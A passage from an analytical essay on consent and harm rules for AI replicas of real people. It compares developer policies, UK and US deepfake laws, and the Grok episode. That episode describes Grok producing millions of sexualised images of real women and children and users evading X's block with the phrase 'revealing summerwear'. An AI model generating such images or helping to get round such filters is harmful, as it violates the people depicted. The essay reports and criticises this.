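Adults sign broad releases as well. Mundy-Jackson reports that contestants on *America's Got Talent* permanently give up rights to their likenesses, including for media that do not exist yet. Under Tennessee's law, such rights are "freely assignable". Rothman calls a replica "deceptively-authorized" when someone has a legal right to make it but the person depicted never knowingly approved that use. In one case, the company Lovo paid two voice actors for recordings, told them these were for "research purposes only", and then sold clones of their voices. In 2025, a federal court allowed their claims under New York law to go ahead.

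The consent rule can forbid uses like Lovo's because they go beyond what the person agreed to, as the shop assistant's replica did. The rule is harder to use against a sale in which a performer reads every page, takes legal advice and knowingly gives up all future control of her replica.

Rothman would not allow that sale, because she thinks the rights to a living person's name, likeness and voice must stay with that person. "No one should own another person," she told a congressional subcommittee in 2024. An owner could make the performer appear to say or do things that disgust her, for as long as the replica exists. The public would suffer too, because it could not tell what the performer had chosen to do. Long, broad licences have much the same effect as a sale, which is one of Rothman's objections to the proposed NO FAKES Act.

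Defenders of freedom of contract reply that selling one's likeness may be foolish but is a person's own choice. Rothman answers in Popp that the law already stops people from selling their votes, or themselves into slavery, at any price.

Neither comparison is perfect. The ban on selling votes mainly protects other voters, and clear labels could protect audiences from replicas without banning the sale. Slavery is a closer comparison, because in both cases the seller binds her future self. Mill would let people make terrible bargains, but even he thought that nobody should be free to give up their freedom. A performer who sells her replica, however, gives up only part of her liberty, though an important part, because she can still move house, change careers and denounce the buyer.

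A more practical argument for freedom of contract is that performers also benefit from being able to make binding promises. A studio might expect a film with a performer's replica in the lead to cost $10 million and earn $14 million. If there is a 30% chance that she will withdraw permission before the release, leaving the film worthless, its expected earnings fall to $9.8 million. The studio will not make the film, and she will not get paid.

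This is a good argument against letting performers withdraw from everything at any time. It is weaker against Rothman's position, which is mainly about performers knowingly approving particular uses. A performer could read the script, approve the film and give up the right to stop it, without also giving the studio control over every later film.

A ban on broader sales might help performers as a group. If one actor can offer a studio permanent rights, others may have to do the same to get work, leaving most of them with less control and no advantage over one another. Rothman expects this pressure wherever performers lack a strong union. That pressure does not explain why a rich, retired star should be unable to sell. Mundy-Jackson argues that courts should refuse to enforce perpetual deepfake licences, at least until legislatures decide otherwise, because they raise questions about personhood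 as well as property.

The best compromise is probably to let people make binding promises about uses they have seen and approved, and to let them keep control of all other uses. This would mostly hurt unknown performers whose only offer comes from a buyer who wants the rights to every use.

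## What AI developers tell their models to do

Developers have had to choose rules while these arguments go on, and a company usually publishes its choices in several documents. Its model specification describes how its models should behave, and the company trains them with that in mind. Its usage policy sets out what customers may do with the product. Its system prompt contains the instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation in the company's own app.

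Anthropic and OpenAI both combine the consent rule and the harm rule, requiring permission for some uses of a real person and judging others by harm. They also have rules that depend on something else, such as whether the result would deceive anyone.

### Whose instructions count

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It uses the word "principals" for the people Claude acts for, mainly its users and the companies that build products on it. Claude should also give weight to other people's interests, but it does not take instructions from them. The colleague in the running example is not a principal, so Claude should care what happens to her but is not bound to obey if she tells it to stop.

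This arrangement suits the harm rule, which depends only on what would happen to the real person involved. The consent rule would let that person, who is outside the conversation, overrule the user. A developer could still adopt it, since a solicitor also takes instructions from a client but cannot sell the neighbour's house on those instructions alone.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". The rehearsal concerns the user's working life, but it imitates the colleague's way of speaking. Whether it falls within the user's purview depends on whether people have authority over their own personas, and the two rules differ on that.

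The constitution treats consent as one of several factors that affect how much weight a possible harm should get. Its example is a user who wants information that could be dangerous only to that user. Consent makes the harm easier to accept in that case, as it does for Mill. Under this factor, a lack of consent does not make a harmless act wrong, so it has no bearing on the persona. The constitution also lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh, which gives the colleague some protection but not a veto.

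Consent matters more in the definition of deception. Roughly, Claude deceives people if it tries to give them false beliefs that they have not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was happening. This test protects the people Claude addresses. Claude would break the rule by writing to the colleague and pretending to be an old friend of hers, even if the message did her no harm. If Claude imitates her for a user who knows it is an imitation, nobody acquires a false belief. The honesty rules also cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so when a user wants help deceiving someone else, for instance by fabricating a chat, Claude is supposed to decide by weighing the harm.

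OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) likewise gives the subject no place in its chain of command. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users come next, followed by guidelines that context can override even without an explicit instruction.

The Spec's default against abuse protects the subject of a request, but the requester can waive it even when the subject is someone else. The model should not gratuitously insult individuals unless someone explicitly tells it to. If a user complains about a coworker who types slowly, the model sympathises without joining in. In the Spec's example of an acceptable roast, a short and balding professor asks for jokes about himself, so the subject has plainly agreed. But as worded, the default would also let the professor request a roast of a colleague, as long as it broke no other rule.

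### Facts about people

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Protect people's privacy" among the rules of the first draft in May 2024. In the October 2025 version, it is a root rule. The model must refuse to give out people's private or sensitive details, even those a web search would find. The rule does not mention the subject's consent or require the model to expect harm before refusing.

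Public figures get a different test. The model should be able to provide information about them that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". In the Spec's example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give her office's contact details but refuse a request for her personal mobile number. It should also be willing to list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, because they advertise those numbers to attract customers, although they are hardly public figures. In these examples, the answer depends more on the kind of information than on the kind of person, which is close to exempting topics from the consent rule.

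Another user wants to approach a company called Acme about a partnership and asks for every employee's email, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details even if they have leaked. It should also suggest a better way to start the conversation, because the Spec treats a bare refusal as a mistake.

The outcome changes when the user supplies the information, as when a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce it, and refusing is again a mistake. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the numbers, so reformatting them adds very little risk, and that many other tools could do the job. The model should assume that the user "has the rights and permissions to provide the content", because OpenAI's terms forbid customers from violating other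 people's rights.

This is mostly a counterfactual harm argument, with a weak assumption about permission added. The graduates presumably agreed to appear in a directory for other graduates, not on a marketing company's texting list. The claim about risk is also slightly hasty, because a spreadsheet makes it easier to text 4,000 strangers than a long PDF does. But somebody organising a reunion needs the same spreadsheet, and people who upload alumni directories are probably organising reunions more often than planning spam, which is a better reason for the model to help than assumed permission.

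OpenAI has since revised the Spec. The revision of August 18, 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the model's description of its own abilities, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on October 29, which reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that one of these values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which could cover someone like the colleague.

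OpenAI's October release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists no change to the rules on privacy or likeness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a comparison of the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The 2025 examples are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, although the company adjusted some defaults.

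Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers, and its rules on personal information take several forms. The clause on tracking is a consent rule. Customers may not target or track a person by monitoring their location, movements, communications or online activities without their consent, whether or not harm results. The clause on doxxing is a harm rule based on purpose. It bars customers from unmasking anonymous people or compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target".

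Suppose a user is about to negotiate with a former business partner and asks Claude to summarise everything she has published. The dossier clause allows this because the user's purpose is innocent. If he asks for a weekly report on what she posts and whom she meets, the tracking clause forbids it unless she agrees. The boundary is not very sharp, since tracking also includes analysing data that somebody collected earlier, so a strict reader could object to the summary as well. Anthropic exempts journalism and anonymised analysis from these clauses unless someone uses that work for a forbidden purpose.

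Another clause covers profiles that a customer builds from several sources to sell or disclose to others. It applies only if the people profiled do not know and have not agreed, and the profile also furthers a use that the policy prohibits. The clause therefore nearly requires both a lack of consent and harm before it prohibits a profile.

Another clause forbids scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". On one reading, telling people about the score is enough, so a landlord who informed his tenants could score them even if they objected.

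The policy also bars collecting private information "without permission", but does not specify whose permission is needed. For example, an employer might hand over its staff's health records without their permission. The clause protects the staff in that case only if it is read as requiring the staff's permission, not just the employer's.

### Imitations

When a customer imitates someone, Anthropic's policy mainly prohibits deception. Customers may not impersonate real people to attribute content to them falsely or to mislead an audience about its source. Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction are exempt. The policy allows the private rehearsal because the only audience is the user, who knows who wrote the words. It prohibits the firm from phoning 400 clients with a clone of its financial adviser's voice, even though he agreed to the clone. A rule against deception therefore prohibits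 calls that the consent rule and the harm rule can both allow.

The policy also gives some help to the job applicant whom a recruiter imitated in private and then rejected. Anthropic classes candidate screening as a "high-risk" use, so a qualified person must review the model's recommendation, and the applicant must learn that AI played a part in the decision. She still cannot refuse, but the disclosure gives her a reason to ask questions. A recruiter could try to avoid these requirements by calling the mock interview research, since internal research is exempt as long as it isn't itself the recommendation.

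Claude's instructions are stricter than the usage policy in one respect. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026) lets Claude write creative content about fictional characters but tells it to avoid creative content about "real, named public figures" and persuasive content that attributes invented quotations to them. In the Claude app, Claude may therefore refuse a comedian's request for a ridiculous speech for a president, although the usage policy permits labelled satire.

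The same sentence does not mention private people, so it protects the former colleague less than it protects a president. This is the opposite of the usual exception for public figures. The restriction makes more sense as a precaution against harm, because an invented quotation from a president can spread worldwide within hours, while few people outside the office would care about one from the colleague.

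The prompt also has an instruction that Claude avoid speculating about anyone's motives "unless specifically asked". A persona that explains why the colleague was angry is speculating about motives, but the user has asked for it. The prompt has several paragraphs on how to avoid drawing protected characters such as Sonic the Hedgehog, but only one sentence on creative writing about real people.

OpenAI avoids the question of consent for voices by limiting which ones the model may use. Under the 2025 Spec, a speaking model should use only the preset voice the user or developer has selected, and may vary its tone and pace only as far as a person could. This prevents the model from cloning people's voices against their will, but it also prevents a woman who is losing her speech to illness from using the model to speak in her old voice.

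Anthropic and OpenAI both have strict rules on sexual images, but they give different reasons. Anthropic's ban on "non-consensual intimate imagery" and tools for making it sounds like a consent rule, though a separate clause prohibits sexually explicit content in general, so a subwho agreed would still not get the image. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI described sexual deepfakes and revenge porn as "potentially harmful uses" against which it was drawing a hard line, even while it explored allowing erotica for adults. This is an argument from harm for banning a whole kind of act, whether or not a particular image would hurt anyone, so it also covers a deepfake that only its maker ever sees.

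| Rule | What decides the case | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: private details | The kind of information | Flat ban |
| OpenAI: public figures | Whether the facts are already public and unlikely to do harm | Harm rule |
| OpenAI: files the user uploads | Low added risk, with permission assumed | Harm rule |
| Anthropic: tracking | The person's consent | Consent rule |
| Anthropic: dossiers | A harmful purpose | Harm rule |
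| Anthropic: profiles for sale or disclosure | No agreement, and a prohibited purpose | Both-grounds prohibition |
| Anthropic: impersonation | Whether it misleads anyone | None of them |
| Anthropic: sexually explicit content | The kind of content | Flat ban |

The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI lists using personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent" as an example of a violation. Under this rule, consent matters only where the law requires it, so the same request could be acceptable in one country and forbidden in another. xAI's acceptable use policy bans pornographic depictions of a person's likeness and makes no exception for people who consent. Its Grok model still undressed real women in pictures around the start of 2026.

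### From refusals to recorded consent

OpenAI's rules for images have changed more than its rules for text. Its 2023 image model, DALL·E 3, declined requests that named a public figure, even if the picture was harmless. In March 2025 the company replaced that rule with the harm test and the opt-out list that Jang described. The list is most useful to people who expect strangers to depict them, such as an actress with an agent, who may well sign up, whereas the shop assistant from the 2015 photograph has probably never heard of it.

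OpenAI treats photographs that users upload for editing differently, and expects users to have the consent of the people in them. This is sensible because the person in an uploaded photograph is often a friend, a classmate or an ex-partner. The company's usage policies of October 2025 also prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. This clause works like a both-grounds prohibition, except that the two grounds are lack of consent and deception, rather than lack of consent and harm. It doesn't prohibit an obvious cartoon made without consent, or the adviser's phone calls, because he agreed to them. Anthropic's impersonation clause does forbid the calls.

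Sora, the video app that OpenAI launched in September 2025, came much closer to the consent rule. Before anyone else could put a living person in a video, that person had to make a short recording of their face and voice in the app. OpenAI used the recording to check their identity and capture their likeness. They then chose who could use their likeness. They could see every video that included them, even other people's drafts, and could remove videos or withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI soon added settings that let people rule out particular uses, such as political commentary.

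By the standards of valid consent, this was a good system. People could withdraw their permission, see how others were using their likeness, and make their permission fairly specific. Consent was weaker for those who opened their likeness to everyone, since they could not know how strangers would use it. Removing a video from Sora also did not remove copies already downloaded.

The opt-in system could not cover the dead, who cannot record anything. Sora allowed videos of historical figures without permission, and users made many of dead celebrities, including some insulting ones. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. In October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of his estate, and let representatives of other recently deceased people ask to opt out on their behalf.

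An estate's objection reflects what the heirs want, which may differ from what the dead person would have wanted. It can also block a respectful history lesson along with the insults. A harm test would deal with the insults more precisely, but someone would have to judge thousands of clips.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app. The permissions that people had recorded applied only inside Sora, so they had never restricted what anyone did with other video tools.

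### When the user says she agreed

Most requests come with no recording, so the model has only the user's word. OpenAI's 2025 Spec is not consistent about how to treat it. The model assumes that the user has permission in the case of the alumni directory, but disregards permission altogether for political persuasion. It must not write political messages tailored to a specific person, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate. Although he clearly consents, the model should still give him only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get round the rule by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

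The two answers are consistent if they depend on how much harm could come from believing a liar. A user who lies about a directory usually gets a spreadsheet they could have made anyway, while a user who lies about persuasion could get a message designed to work on a particular neighbour. But then whether the model should accept a claim of consent depends on the predicted harm, so a developer that adopts the consent rule for text has to rely partly on the harm rule whenever it cannot check the claim.

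Some invented numbers show how little a bare claim is worth. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a clone of another person's voice, and 300 of them have that person's permission. The model asks whether they have it. All 300 say yes, and so do 500 of the other 700. Of the 800 who say yes, 300 are telling the truth, or 37.5%, compared with 30% before the model asked. In general,

odds of permission after a "yes" = odds before × (share of permitted users who say yes ÷ share of the others who say yes).

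Here the odds before the answer were 300 to 700. Multiplying them by 1 ÷ (500/700), or 1.4, gives 300 to 500. If everyone without permission lied, the multiplier would be 1 and the answer would provide no evidence.

Asking about permission does turn away 200 people who were honest or had not thought about it until asked. It also gives the company a clearer reason to suspend the 500 who lied, if it finds out. Yet the 2025 Spec tells the model never to ask users about their *intent* in order to decide whether to comply, which rules out the closest thing a chatbot has to Mill's poison register. A question about intent would presumably filter users in much the same way, so this rule looks like a mistake for requests about real people, at least where a wrong answer could hurt someone badly.

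Askell and colleagues suggest a different way to deal with users whom Claude cannot verify. Claude should imagine, say, 1,000 users sending the same message for different reasons, and choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer can do so little damage. This reasoning is the same as in the earlier calculation about a thousand personas, but without the numbers.

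The device suits the harm rule. Of the 800 users who claim permission for a voice clone, 500 are lying, and the harm rule depends on what those 500 will do with it. The policy can be permissive if nearly all of them want to make a birthday greeting, but not if fifty plan to phone the subject's grandmother and ask for money in the subject's voice. A claim of consent still has some value as evidence, because someone who asked the subject is less likely to be planning to defraud her family.

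Under the consent rule, the model in the same exercise has two bad options. It can help all 800 people and wrong 500 subjects, or refuse all 800 and disappoint the 300 who did what the rule required. The model cannot tell the two groups apart, so no wording of its reply avoids this choice.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but they make exceptions, including for cases where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Consent claims are such a case, because once users learn that claiming consent gets a request granted, they will claim it. For the worst uses, such as sexual images of a named person, it is therefore reasonable to refuse regardless of what the user says about permission, even though some users will be telling the truth.

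Recorded consent improves the odds that an approved voice is used with permission, because the evidence comes from the person whose voice it is. Suppose that the owners of 280 of the 300 permitted voices complete an identity-checked recording, the other 20 give up halfway, and seven of the 700 other users pass the check with a fake.

| | Clones with permission | Clones without permission | Share with permission |
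|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks nothing | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The model asks the user | 300 | 500 | 37.5% |
| The subject makes a recording | 280 | 7 | 97.6% |

The recording shows that the right person took part, but not that she did so freely or understood what people would do with the clone. A controlling husband can stand behind the phone while his wife reads out the words, and an employer can make the recording a condition of the job. These problems remain even if the identity check never fails. Running the check also requires a company to store people's faces and voices.

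It would not help with the colleague's persona either, because a check can compare two faces but cannot reliably match a few pages of pasted posts to the woman who wrote them. Recorded consent works best for realistic replicas of living people who are willing to take part. For private text, a developer that wants to follow the consent rule has to either trust the user or refuse.

### How closely models follow the rules

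Published rules describe what a company intends, but its models may not fully follow them. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI still warns in its revised Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated audit of whether models follow their developers' specifications. The audit generates prompts to test individual statements from the specifications and uses AI models to judge the answers. It covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The judges included the developers' own models, which could share the blind spots of the models they were judging. In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test suite for its Model Spec, which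 Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

An overall score is not much use for judging how a model treats real people, because a model could do well on honesty and tone and still hand out home addresses. A more useful test would send pairs of requests that differ only in whether the user claims permission, whether the person is a senator or a neighbour, or whether the result is for private use or publication. If the answers changed only when the user claimed permission, the model would be applying a consent rule that anyone could defeat by lying. If they changed with the stated use, it would be applying something closer to a harm rule, even if the published documents suggested otherwise.

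Such a test could show what a model does, but outsiders would often have trouble finding out why. Willison, a programmer who follows Claude's system prompts closely, reports that Anthropic has still not published crucial parts of them, so a refusal could come from an instruction that nobody outside the company has read.

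## Laws on sexual images and digital replicas

Criminal laws are easier to compare than developers' policies because they must state what a prosecutor has to prove. For sexual images, legislators have mostly chosen among three elements: lack of consent from the person depicted, the defendant's intent to harm that person, and actual harm.

Someone who shares a sexual image can cause harm without intending it, or intend harm without causing it. Suppose a man sends a nude picture of his ex-girlfriend to a friend to show off, hoping she will never hear of it. She finds out and is too ashamed to go to work for a month. Another man posts a nude picture of his ex to humiliate her, but the site deletes it before anyone looks. A law that requires an intention to hurt covers only the second man, and a law that requires actual harm covers only the first. A law based on consent covers both, because neither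 woman agreed to have her picture shared.

### How England dropped intent

The barristers' chambers 5KBW (2024) explains that, until 2024, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove both that someone shared a private sexual image without consent and that they intended to cause distress.

The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) argues against this rule. The Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, found that the existing offences covered only two motives, sexual gratification and a wish to distress or humiliate. But people also share intimate images for a laugh, for money, for status or in exchange for other images. A prosecution could fail even when someone admitted sharing a picture, because nobody could prove the motive. The 2015 offence also excluded pictures altered to make them sexual, so it did not cover deepfakes.

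The Commission proposed a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. People who did it to humiliate someone, or for sexual gratification, would face longer sentences. The Commission advised against making prosecutors prove harm, because victims react in different ways and having to prove their suffering would discourage some of them from coming forward. Courts could still consider harm when sentencing.

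Parliament adopted much of this for the sharing of intimate images in the *Online Safety Act 2023*, and the new offences took effect on January 31, 2024. They cover images that "appear to show" someone in an intimate state, including deepfakes. The maximum sentence rises to two years if the person sharing the image intended to cause distress or acted for sexual gratification.

Parliament went further than the Commission, which had opposed any offence of merely making an image. The Commission had heard that making one could cause similar harms, but thought most of the harm came from sharing the image or threatening to.

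### The argument in the House of Lords

The government's first draft of a law against making sexual deepfakes still depended on motive. It covered people who made one without consent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for somebody's sexual gratification. Someone who made a nude deepfake of a colleague out of boredom could have argued that he had neither purpose.

The justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, moved this amendment on January 28, 2025 and said in the same speech that the government would drop it. Its replacement would require an intention to create the image and no further intent. Lord Pannick, a barrister, gave one reason for the change in the debate, warning that an intent test would let defendants offer "all sorts of spurious explanations" (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)*, 2025). Defendants can lie about consent too, but a belief in consent has to be reasonable,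 and motive is much harder for a court to check than what a defendant did to find out whether the person depicted agreed.

Baroness Owen, who led the campaign for the offence, was more concerned about how an intent test affects victims. She told UKTN about a woman who had to search through old messages for evidence that the man knew how much he was hurting her (*Traumatising deepfake AI porn must be banned says Baroness Owen*, 2024). Prosecutors have to prove intent, but the evidence is often on the victim's phone.

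Lord Browne read out part of a briefing by Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University. McGlynn argued that making such an image violates a woman's sexual autonomy, because someone else decides how she appears and acts. Victims experience it as a sexual assault. The file also remains a threat, because its maker or a hacker can release it at any moment. Many young women fear that somebody will make such an image of them.

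Most of these points are about harm, but McGlynn used them to support an offence that does not require proof of harm. The argument and the offence are consistent, just as preventing harm can justify banning all trespass, including the harmless nap.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without her consent or a reasonable belief that she consents. Requesting one is a separate offence, whether or not anyone makes it and wherever the maker is. Browne had compared requesting an image from someone abroad to phoning a supplier in Colombia to order cocaine. The image must look like a photograph or film, so the offences do not cover drawings. This is roughly the line between deepfakes and art that Kirkpatrick defends.

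The Lords disagreed about one remaining defence, "reasonable excuse". Pannick could not think of any case in which it should succeed. Owen worried about people who claimed an artistic purpose, according to Parallel Parliament's record of a later debate. The minister answered that the government "simply cannot know all the circumstances" that future technology might create, the Northern Times reported. An engineer testing whether a company's filter blocks sexual images might have such an excuse, though she could usually test it on pictures of volunteers. The defendant has to prove the excuse, and ministers must review the defence within two years of the offence taking effect.

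Prosecutors must start a case within three years of the offence and within six months of getting enough evidence. Even without an intent requirement, they cannot bring a case for a woman who first finds the image four years after the offence. Owen had wanted the time limit to run instead from the day the victim learns of the image.

### What American prosecutors must prove

The TAKE IT DOWN Act keeps both intent and harm, as alternatives. To convict someone over a deepfake of an adult, a prosecutor has to prove that:

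1. the defendant knowingly published it through an online service;
2. it is an intimate image of an identifiable adult that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one;
3. that adult did not consent to its publication;
4. it does not depict anything the adult voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting;
5. what it depicts is not a matter of public concern; and
6. the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused the adult harm.

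For genuine images, the Act replaces the third element with a privacy test. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when someone took or obtained the image. For images of children, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody, but they need not prove harm or lack of consent.

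The sixth element may not help many defendants, because psychological harm counts. But it requires prosecutors to ask the victim for evidence of her distress, which the Law Commission wanted to avoid. If she is angry but not harmed, and the publisher only wanted attention, prosecutors may have no case.

The second element could also leave a gap, because a large "AI-generated" label across the picture might make it distinguishable from a real one and so take it outside the offence. Kugler and Pace's survey suggests that most Americans would find a pornographic deepfake unacceptable even with such a label.

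Under the same Act's removal duty, the person in the image does not have to show harm or anyone's intent, and the exclusion for matters of public concern does not apply. She sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. U.S. Congress gave platforms a year from the Act's passage in May 2025 to set up the process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty.

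So the Act applies something like a both-grounds prohibition to the publisher and a consent rule to the platform. The difference is reasonable, because a mistaken conviction can put someone in prison for two years, which is far worse than mistakenly removing a picture. Britain has since adopted its own 48-hour removal duty, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*.

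### Grok undresses people

The first large test of these laws came at the end of 2025. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests on Musk's social network X. On December 29, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. People used it to make images of women in bikinis or lingerie and in sexual poses, often in replies to the women's own posts. Musk reposted pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

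heise online's *Analyses* lists some of the people whom researchers recognised in the images, including Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez and Kamala Harris. There were also underage actresses in tiny bikinis, and a student whose undressed selfie was still online days later. After the British MP Jess Asato condemned Grok in public, users made a fake image of her in a bikini and a video of someone chloroforming her before a sexual assault, as Blum-Dumontet describes.

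Three groups tried to measure the scale:

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European non-profit | 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |
| The New York Times | 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7 | about 1.8 million sexualised images of women, by extrapolation |
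| The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit | a random 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made from December 29 to January 8 | about 65% sexualised, or roughly 3 million images |

Bouchaud (2026) also collected 50,000 requests to Grok for the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand, according to the copy of its article in U.S. House of Representatives records (2026).

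The Center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which it scaled up to more than 23,000. Even if every image was classified correctly, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Center's estimate of 3 million sexualised images in total is statistically more precise but harder to interpret. "Sexualised" included ordinary swimwear and underwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The Center also could not tell whether Grok had edited a real photograph or invented a person, or whether the people shown had agreed, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The 3 million is therefore not a count of non-consensual images, but if only one in ten was an edit of a real person who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 in eleven days.

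X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9. This was criticized in a comment from the University of Oxford (2026) for seeming to turn non-consensual sexual images into a premium service. On January 14, X added technical limits and said Grok would no longer put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", but it blocked such edits only where they were illegal. Blum-Dumontet reports that even there, users could bypass the block by asking for "revealing summerwear". The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

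Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. On January 12 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images and removed them quickly enough. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

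The episode also exposed a delay in Britain, where Parliament had passed a law the previous summer against making intimate deepfakes, but ministers had not brought it into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) credits the controversy with prompting them to act. They signed the order on January 15, and the offence took effect on February 6, after most of the images had appeared.

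In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh called on the European Commission to act and complained that X had blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into the problem. In March 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments each backed amending the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images.

### Testing nudity, harm and consent

Most laws on these images also depend on what the picture shows. American law covers uncovered genitals, female nipples and sexually explicit conduct, so an edit that puts someone in a bikini is normally outside it. In England, "intimate" includes breasts or buttocks covered only by underwear, but excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public". An ordinary bikini is probably excluded too, but a transparent one is not.

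Four pictures, three of them from the Grok episode, show how much depends on the test. The fourth is from a hypothetical case in which a user asks an image model to remove a woman's hijab from a photograph and sends the result to her conservative family.

| The picture | Nudity alone | Harm alone | Consent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's selfie, undressed | forbids, if the result is nude | forbids, if the student is hurt | forbids |
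| The MP in a bikini | allows | depends on its effect on her | forbids |
| Bill Gates in a bikini | allows | probably allows | forbids, unless he agreed |
| The woman without her hijab | allows | forbids, if her family punishes her | forbids |

Nudity is an especially poor test of harm for the woman whose hijab the model removed. Blum-Dumontet's organisation, Chayn, found that pictures like this can end a marriage or even a life among Pakistani women, including those in the diaspora. The Law Commission had heard similar evidence and accepted that the harm could be serious. But it declined to cover images that are intimate only within a particular religious group, because the offence would become too uncertain and the sender might not know what the image meant to the person shown.

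The second reason is weaker for an edit than for a holiday photo, because a user who tells a model to remove a woman's hijab knows she was wearing one. A law could cover edits that remove religious clothing without requiring courts to decide what every community considers intimate.

Still, nudity has the practical advantage that a filter can detect it. A picture doesn't show whether its subject agreed to it or how she will feel about it, so the Center's researchers could count pictures of people in bikinis but not the number of victims. A platform that has to screen millions of images before anyone complains will inevitably rely on what they look like. It can consider consent after a subject objects, but by then she may already have been harmed.

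A harm test also works poorly at this speed. The Center estimated that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute, too many for X or a prosecutor to ask how each one affected the person in it. The test doesn't settle who is responsible either, because the user typed the request but Grok made the picture and posted it. X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

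England's requesting offence applies to users. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added an offence that applies to companies. Since June 29, 2026, it has been a crime to make or supply a tool for generating intimate images of people. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the supplier was providing it for that use. Suppliers have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the subject's consent. The supplier of a general image model with strong safeguards should therefore be safe from prosecution, but the supplier of an app that advertises undressing is not. To sell such a tool legally, a company would probably need something like the identity-checked recordings that Sora used.

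### Replicas that are not sexual

Once a law covers ordinary pictures and voices, it can no longer use nudity to limit its reach. American states have relied mainly on the right of publicity, which lets people sue over the use of their identity. Goodyear (2026), in *Kodak to Deepfakes*, traces it to fears about the first portable cameras, and to an 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy. A claimant generally has to show that:

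1. the defendant used her identity;
2. the defendant gained an advantage, in many states a commercial one;
3. she did not consent; and
4. she suffered an injury.

These elements fit the case of an actress whose face appears in an unauthorised advertisement. They fit poorly with a case Goodyear describes, in which an educator in Baltimore received death threats and nearly lost their job over a fake recording of them shouting racist slurs. The educator had suffered, but the recording was not used to sell anything. Goodyear wants courts to accept any kind of advantage, including revenge, as some states nearly do already. Goodyear also wants them to treat injury to dignity as injury. These changes would protect people whose faces have no market value. But if losing control of one's likeness counts as an injury to dignity, the law becomes a consent rule.

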